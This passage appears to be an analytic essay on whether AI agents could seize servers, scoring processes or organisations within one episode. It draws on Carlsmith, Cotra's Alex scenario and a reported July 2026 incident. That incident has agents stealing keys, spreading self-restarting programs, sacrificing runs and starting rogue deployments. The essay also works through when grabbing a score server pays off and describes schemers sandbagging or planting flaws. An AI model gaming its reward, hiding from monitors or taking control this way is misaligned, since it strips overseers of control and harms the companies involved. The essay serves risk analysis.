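The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, thinks this is wrong or at least misleading. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder than the gravity of another apple half a metre away, so no webcam could show that the apples attract each other. In the 1790s, Henry Cavendish measured such an attraction with a purpose-built balance, a 160-kilogram ball and a cage to keep out the wind. Titotal argues that an AI would have needed the same experiments people used to work out the laws of physics, though it could have worked out the laws from them much faster.

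Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the argument more cautiously on the website of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they concede that minds a thousand times faster would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster, as Amdahl's law implies. But an agent can sometimes find the answer in old data, replace a slow test with many quick, less reliable ones, or build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right.

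Better methods and tools can speed up research, but developing them takes time. The Human Genome Project finished two years early because researchers kept improving their methods, and they mapped most of the genome in the last two years, but the project still took 13 years. Physicists waited years for the eclipse of 1919 to test general relativity. Satellites could have tested it in less than a day, but somebody would first have had to build and launch them.

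There is now some direct evidence that better thinking can reduce the amount of testing needed. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had AI models and 24 human experts design experiments for eight AI research problems. A separate coding agent ran the experiments, one at a time on a single chip, with up to 40 hours of chip time. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with chip time as the best human attempt on each problem, so it could match the results of 40 hours of human-designed experiments in about 17 hours. The estimate is very uncertain (95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37), but the leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

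This saving reduces *D*, the waiting, but the problems gave quick feedback. Jaffe and Sherburn also warn that more chips can't replace a longer run, because extra chips add experiments to each round without adding rounds.

To test whether AI could discover rules it couldn't have memorised, the British research agency ARIA put AI agents into five simulated worlds, including a chemistry and an ecology, whose laws were unlike those on Earth. ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) reports that the leading models had become much better at this in six months, but unevenly across subjects. These agents learned by trial and error, which takes little time in a simulation. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test closer to Yudkowsky's claim, which would give an AI everything people knew before a past breakthrough and check whether it could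 make that breakthrough without new data.

Yudkowsky's conclusion requires that existing data already contain most of what an agent needs and that its designs work on the first or second attempt. Amodei's requires only that some essential step is slow and has no substitute. Which of them is right probably varies between projects, and it matters a great deal for what AI could do in a year. It matters less for a four-hour episode, because even in Yudkowsky's story the plan takes three days.

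### People in slow motion

To explain the speed difference, the AI researcher Andrew Critch shows people a video, shot from a train, of a platform where the passengers barely move. *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps* describes how he asks viewers to imagine AI systems that make decisions and act 10 million times as fast as people for a year. People would look like plants or rocks to such systems, and Critch fears that the systems would give them about as much consideration.

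The figure of 10 million compares how often a transistor can switch with how often a brain cell can fire. It doesn't measure how fast any AI thinks, and today's agents are far slower, at perhaps six to 20 times human speed. The video is a better match for them, since one commenter calculated that it was slowed down about 26 times, close to the estimate for an agent on the fastest services.

Other commenters objected that thinking faster doesn't make objects move faster. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a drone flying 100 times as fast would need at least 10,000 times the energy. Critch's picture of nearly motionless people is useful for seeing how much an agent could do between two human decisions, but an agent whose plan needs a person to sign a form still has to wait for the signature.

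### How fast machines could build more machines

An agent would depend less on people if machines could do the physical work, including building more machines. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast such an economy could grow. Binder used US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, replaced the human workers in the model with robots and chips, and calculated the fastest possible growth if the economy put all its output into expanding.

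By this calculation, the economy would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If it reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. Binder considers the calculation conservative because it uses 2017 production methods and assumes no new inventions.

Getting there would be slower because today's economy has few robots and few of the machines that make them. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Wartime production also suggests a gradual build-up. Denain and Rivière found that sudden demand had typically raised yearly growth in output by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. US synthetic rubber grew much faster, but still took four years to become an industry, even with government money and wartime urgency. If a similar shock hit robot-making at the end of 2027, they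 think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million. They assume ordinary human managers run the expansion, so a very capable AI might do better.

The most extreme estimates are far higher. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for an economy that doubles every week, and the limits on natural resources that might prevent it. They expect AI to direct human workers first, followed by machines that copy themselves and finally manufacturing with atomic precision. Nobody has built the machines for the last two phases.

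None of these rates would give an agent much within an episode. An economy that doubles every year grows by 0.03% in four hours, and one that doubles every week grows by 1.7%.

### Taking over what already exists

Building is slow, but an agent may be able to use what others have built. A data centre that took 122 days to set up is useful to whoever controls its computers, and OpenAI's agents gained that kind of control at Hugging Face within hours of first running code there. The people in Yudkowsky's story likewise use the aliens' laboratories instead of building their own.

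How much an agent gains depends on what it seizes. Stolen computing power is useful at once because a thief can use it just as its owner did. A chip factory is much less useful to an intruder, who could stop production within minutes but would have to wait about three months for new chips, while hundreds of staff kept the machines running and the owner tried to regain control.

A threat can be quicker because the owner hands over what is demanded. On May 7, 2021, criminals demanded a ransom from Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States, after locking up its data. The company shut down the pipeline within about an hour and paid roughly $4.4 million in bitcoin within about a day. But the criminals had been in its network since April 29, and US authorities recovered most of the bitcoin a month later.

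A threat gives leverage only while the victim believes that the attacker can carry it out and that giving in will prevent it. It reveals the attack to the victim, so defenders can start responding at once. An agent might get a single concession this way, such as a password or a payment. To control an organisation for a year, the agent would have to keep the threat working throughout, while the organisation looked for a way to remove it.

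### A dictatorship that fell in a day

Governments have fallen within hours, though control over a whole society might seem impossible to win that quickly. On April 25, 1974, a group of army officers overthrew the dictatorship that had ruled Portugal for more than 40 years. *O 25 de Abril de 1974 em Portugal e no Mundo* (Oliveira, 2021) describes what came before and after.

| Event | When | Time from the signal |
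|---|---|---|
| Junior officers begin regular meetings | Summer 1973 | 7–10 months before |
| The officers write a political programme | Early 1974 | Weeks before |
| A song on the radio confirms that the operation will go ahead | April 25, 1974, 00:25 | |
| The dictatorship is clearly finished | Late afternoon | About 17 hours after |
| Portugal elects an assembly to write a constitution | April 1975 | A year after |
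| The new constitution takes effect | April 1976 | Two years after |

The officers moved so quickly that the government had less than a day to organise a defence. But they already commanded soldiers and had spent months planning together, and 13 years of war in Africa had turned much of the army against the regime. Most of those months of planning count as *D* in the lead-time formula. An agent could have drawn up the plans in an afternoon, but the officers' willingness to overthrow the government grew gradually, much as personal trust does. Even then, one infantry regiment pulled out before the first radio signal, according to the regional news site Sul Informação.

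Taking power was also much easier than deciding what to do with it. That night, General António de Spínola, who became president, got the officers to remove from their programme a promise to free all political prisoners. Crowds surrounded the prisons, and the prisoners went free anyway. Spínola was out of office within about five months, and his supporters lost two later struggles for power. Portugal had six provisional governments in two years.

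One successful coup shows why lasting control is slow, though not how often such attempts work. Soldiers, officials and ordinary people have to keep cooperating, and any of them can stop. Binder points out that automation could change this, because governments have always needed citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers. If machines filled those roles, an agent that broke into the systems directing them could gain control of a country without winning over its army. Binder estimates that an economy with that many machines would take years to build.

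## Would an agent that cares only about the episode use such leverage, and could the effects outlast it?

An agent may be able to take over a server, or even a country, without having a reason to do it. A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants a high score before the episode ends, and a government or a chip factory is of little use for that. It has most reason to seize the process that produces its score. Whether it tries depends on its chances of finishing in time without anyone stopping it. If it does try, the damage may last long after the episode ends.

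### The motive to seize the scoring process

Carlsmith expects a reward-on-the-episode seeker to take control of its scoring if it gets the opportunity and would gain reward by doing so. It also has a reason to seem harmless until it acts if people would shut it down once they discovered its aims. In a long episode, this could look much like a schemer waiting for its chance.

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Cotra imagines a company that trains a model called Alex on a very wide range of tasks, with people scoring much of its work. While people can still check and correct Alex, it gets the best scores by making its work look good, which sometimes means misleading them. The company then sets huge numbers of copies to work on research. The copies work so fast that people can no longer follow the details and can judge only rough results, such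 as whether profits are rising.

Eventually the copies are likely enough to succeed that trying to take control has a higher expected reward than continuing to please people. The company can't remove this incentive by giving higher scores, because a model that always gets the maximum score learns nothing from it. Alex can get the maximum every time only by controlling the scores itself.

Alex would have to seize different things depending on what it counts as reward. If it cares about a number in a database, it could capture the data centre and change the number. If people have to enter the number, it could threaten them. If it wants people to believe that it is doing well, it could show them fake records.

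Cotra's Alex also has to stop people from taking back control and lowering its scores. A model that cares only about the current episode has an easier job, because it needs to keep control just until its score is final.

In the story, Cotra assumes that the company races ahead and takes only basic precautions, to make the argument clear rather than to forecast. But one conclusion applies more widely. If the company punishes a failed takeover attempt with a very low score, the model may learn to avoid only the attempts that people can catch and punish. A takeover that succeeds before anyone understands what is happening would still benefit the model, so the punishment may teach it to wait for a chance to act quickly.

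### When a risky grab pays

Suppose an agent has four hours left in its episode, and honest work would earn it 60 points out of 100 on average. It could instead try to take control of the server that stores its score and give itself 100. As in the earlier example, this involves 40 hours of human work and a half-hour wait. In each hour of the attempt, there is a 20% chance that someone catches the agent. If that happens, or if time runs out, it scores 0. With a lead time of *L* hours, the expected score is

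$$E = \begin{cases} 100 \times 0.8^{L} & \text{if } L \le 4 \\ 0 & \text{if } L > 4 \end{cases}$$

| Agent's speed | Lead time | Expected score from the grab | Expected score from honest work | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times a person's | 4.5 h | 0 | 60 | Honest work |
| 20 times | 2.5 h | 57 | 60 | Honest work |
| 40 times | 1.5 h | 72 | 60 | The grab |

The agent has the same goal in both rows. At 20 times human speed, it can finish the attempt within the episode, but the risk is still too high. At 40 times, the attempt is worth the risk because people have an hour less to catch the agent.

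Speed could also make the grab less attractive. A faster agent might do better at honest work, and if that work scored 75 points, the grab would no longer be worthwhile. Acting faster might also make the agent easier to catch. If the chance of being caught rose to 30% an hour, the expected score in the last row would fall to 59.

But if the task is impossible, honest work earns nothing, so any other approach with some chance of success is better. Most of the agents on the message board in July 2026 had impossible tasks. Cotra, one of the investigators, says in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra* (2026) that impossible tasks were much more clearly a cause of the cheating than the fact that the tasks involved hacking. OpenAI had also seen an agent break out of its sandbox during a biology task, after someone failed to provide a working tool that the task required.

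At least one agent on the board weighed a grab in much this way. It had agreed to test a new cheating method on its own submission, but then estimated that the method had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of ruining its result. According to METR, it called off the test minutes before submitting.

### Why Carlsmith worries more about schemers

In his report, Carlsmith estimates a chance of about 25% that ordinary training methods would turn a capable, goal-directed model into a schemer. He considers a schemer more dangerous than a model that cares only about reward on the episode, partly because a schemer's plans can extend over years.

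A reward-on-the-episode seeker is easier to expose than a schemer. Developers can give it what Carlsmith calls an *honest test*, an episode in which bad behaviour earns a high score and the model knows it. For example, they could let it control every part of its own scoring and see what it does. A model that wants only reward has no reason to hold back, but a schemer might, because revealing itself now could mean losing much more power later. Developers also don't know what they would have to offer a schemer to change its mind.

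The model has to believe the offer, which may be hard if developers have deceived it in other tests. If developers then simply train away the behaviour they see, the model may learn to interfere with its score only when it thinks nobody will find out.

A reward-on-the-episode seeker also has no reason to hide what it can do. Carlsmith gives the example of asking a model to hack a computer and make a blue banana appear on the screen. People who couldn't do the hacking themselves can still see whether the banana appears, so the model gets the best score by trying its hardest. A schemer, by contrast, might fail on purpose to make people underestimate it. It might also plant security flaws in the developer's code for later use, or produce safety research designed to fail.

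These are good reasons to prefer a reward-on-the-episode seeker, but they don't make one safe to leave unsupervised for an afternoon with access to its own scores. They also hold only if the model doesn't care what happens after the episode.

### How the effects can outlast the agent's interest in them

An agent that cares only about the current episode has no reason to clean up after itself, so it can cause lasting damage without wanting to. Suppose it deletes a log that would lower its score, along with the only backup. The company loses the log permanently, even though the agent only needed it gone for an hour.

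An agent's programs can also keep running after its own run ends, even if it wanted them only to keep its access during that run. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host Dwarkesh Patel quotes Hugging Face's finding that the agents' programs were spread over 11 machines and restarted if someone deleted them. The company had to wipe and rebuild one of its main clusters.

Later runs may find what earlier ones left behind, as when agents on July 19 used a key that the first group had stolen six days before. The first group had also built easier versions of its impossible tasks but never got OpenAI's system to load them. Cotra concludes from OpenAI's report that the later agents succeeded. METR found that a later group also adopted a method the first agents had invented for signing messages, which let them prove who had sent what. The first group wrote most of this for agents running at the same time,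 but it was still there when later agents ran.

Other lasting effects require an agent that cares about the future. Hiding a flaw in a company's code so that an AI can use it next year takes effort now and brings no reward before the episode ends. Keeping control of a company for months means adapting to each new attempt to remove the intruders. A reward-on-the-episode seeker would do neither, unless somebody rewarded it for each step within an episode.

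A *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without the knowledge of the people whose computers they use, falls somewhere in between. Agents with impossible tasks might start one to get more help before their time runs out. Cotra suggests that such a group could then change as its members copied and instructed each other. Groups that happened to stay hidden well would last, and the survivors might eventually work to keep themselves going, even though the agents that started them never had that aim. This is speculation, but if it happened, a short-term motive would have led to a long-term problem even though none of the original agents were schemers.

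### Reward for this episode, or for every copy?

A *beyond-episode reward seeker* wants high scores beyond its own run, for a larger group such as all copies with the same weights or all later versions of the model. It might accept a lower score now to make later scoring easier to fool, so in practice it is a kind of schemer, and the argument from short episodes doesn't apply to it.

We might expect this broader goal because the text that models learn from usually refers to an AI by a single name, as if all its copies were one individual. Developers also train a consistent character into every copy. If a model starts to seek reward after that, it may take "my reward" to mean the reward of all its copies. In one experiment, a model was asked to write instructions for detecting cheating. It secretly weakened them, even though nobody was going to use them on its own episode. But researchers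 had built that model to cheat, so the result is weak evidence about what ordinary training produces.

Training may push the other way when episodes affect each other. Suppose developers ask a model in one episode to report honestly on cheating in another. A model that covers for its copy loses points, so training makes covering up less likely. Training also discourages copies from helping each other when they work on one program and each gets a score for its own part, because helping takes time away from that part. Even thinking about other episodes uses tokens that could have gone into the task.

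The narrow and broad goals both concern reward and differ mainly in whose reward counts, so a model doesn't have to change much to move from one to the other. This means that training could narrow a broad goal quite easily, but also that a narrow goal could broaden again after training, perhaps through notes that copies leave for each other.

A beyond-episode reward seeker could also protect its goal by behaving in training as if it cared only about the current episode, so that training would have nothing to correct. Developers might accidentally favour such a model, because they reject models that misbehave openly and this one would be trying to pass their tests. This strategy takes planning and a stable idea of which copies count as "itself", and today's models may not be consistent enough for it.

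One person's tentative guess is that 55% of near-future reward-seeking models will care only about the episode, 25% will care about more than the episode and protect that goal, and 20% will care about more than the episode but not protect that goal. If these guesses are right, the argument from short episodes would fail for nearly half of such models, however long the episode is.

How developers score agents also matters. If agents share one score, as the main agent and its subagents do at Alibaba, an agent can help its teammates while still caring only about its own episode. An agent that seems to care about others may therefore just be pursuing the shared score.

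### The agents that gave up their own scores

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents took risks that could only help others. METR reports that coordinators recruited agents for experiments that might ruin the volunteers' own runs. One experiment meant shutting down the program the volunteer was supposed to hack, in the hope that an easier version would replace it. If that didn't happen, the volunteer would almost certainly fail. Another agent tried to trigger a restart of its own system at a peer's request, and its transcript ends right afterwards.

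At first, this looks like bad news for anyone who hopes agents care only about their own episodes. The simplest reading is that these agents wanted good scores for all the agents on the board. Some wrote that a step would help their peers and not themselves, and took it anyway. METR also saw no sign that agents left the work to others while they looked after their own tasks.

But many volunteers thought they had little to lose. If an agent had seen its flag (the secret string it was supposed to retrieve) before it hacked the program, it called itself "poisoned", because it believed the scorer would now reject whatever it submitted. One poisoned agent had a very large budget left and hesitated to end its run for an experiment. After others pressed it, it reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another tried to delay its experiment by two hours, until a colleague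 reminded it of its promise and pointed out that its score was already lost.

These agents gave up little by helping because they had nothing to lose, but that doesn't explain why they helped. An agent that cared only about a score it couldn't get would have had no preference between helping and doing nothing.

OpenAI had trained the agents to work together, which could supply the missing part. If helping each other had often led to higher scores, they might have kept the habit even when it no longer did, much as people tip in restaurants they will never visit again. Patel suggests that earlier training may have given the agents a shared reward. Cotra adds that their altruism had limits, since they tended to accept a risk only when the others stood to gain a lot.

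The agents had also learned from human writing, which has many examples of soldiers and teammates who make sacrifices and keep promises. The agent that wanted two more hours mentioned fairness when it gave in. Fairness may have been its reason, or it may have been following the closest example of what people say in that situation.

The evidence doesn't show which of these explanations is right, and several may be true. A good test would offer the same choice to agents that could still earn a full score and had no training in cooperation. The investigators couldn't run new experiments on the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had made it unavailable even to its own researchers.

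The agents' behaviour matters more to the people defending a system than the explanation for it. Each agent had a limited run, but the project continued beyond it. The case also gives little support to Carlsmith's hope that a reward-on-the-episode seeker might report other AIs. METR's search found only three to six transcripts in which an agent considered telling people, and none did. One reasoned that reporting wasn't its task, and others saw no way to do it. Carlsmith's argument requires that reporting raise the agent's score, and nobody had arranged for that.

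Cotra argues that developers would discard a model that made an effort only in training, because it would be useless as a product. The models they keep go on trying to score well elsewhere, which would explain why the agents cared about their scores in these tests, even though no training would follow.

### Was the attack half way to a takeover?

Cotra wrote in August 2026 that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack felt more than 50% of the way to a full AI takeover. The earlier cases typically involved one agent changing a test or finding an answer file. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Cotra says those plans lasted minutes or at most hours, whereas the July agents ran projects for days and were willing to start some that might have taken weeks. They also collected general resources, such as better internet access, before they knew exactly how these would help.

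Cotra expects that within about six months of the attack report, agents will probably be able to set up a rogue deployment inside an AI company. The deployment could then interfere with the company's monitoring and recruit each new model. As staff handed more work to AI, the deployment could gradually gain control of the company. By then, governments and armies might depend on the company's systems too.

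One reader asked how a takeover would happen, listed possibilities including a sudden coup by robots, a biological weapon and nuclear threats, and argued that most of them would not be available within six months. Another reader answered that Cotra's six months applied only to the first step, the hidden deployment. That is the better reading, and it removes much of the disagreement about timing. A third reader doubted that the agents were "rogue" and suggested that they might just have been trying very hard to finish their tasks and found it useful to hide information.

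That last explanation fits METR's evidence well, but it isn't very reassuring, because the agent has taken over a server even if it did so only to finish a task. A better objection to the 50% figure is that nobody has a scale for measuring the distance to a takeover, and the steps still missing may be the hardest. The July agents hardly thought about people, and those that gained control of OpenAI's systems on July 19 were so conspicuous that staff shut them down the same day.

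Cotra thinks this carelessness could easily disappear. If the agents had learned from the research paper they relied on that people would read their transcripts, they might have tried as hard to deceive people as they did to deceive the scorer. The same models can give relationship advice, which takes a good deal of knowledge about how people think.

Whether a hidden deployment leads to a takeover also depends on the agents' motives. Agents that cared only about today's score could start such a deployment, but they would have no reason to keep it hidden for months while newer models joined. Either some of the agents would have to care about more than today's score, or the deployment would have to change in the way Cotra suggests. Cotra's forecast for the first step covers the period up to about the end of February 2027.
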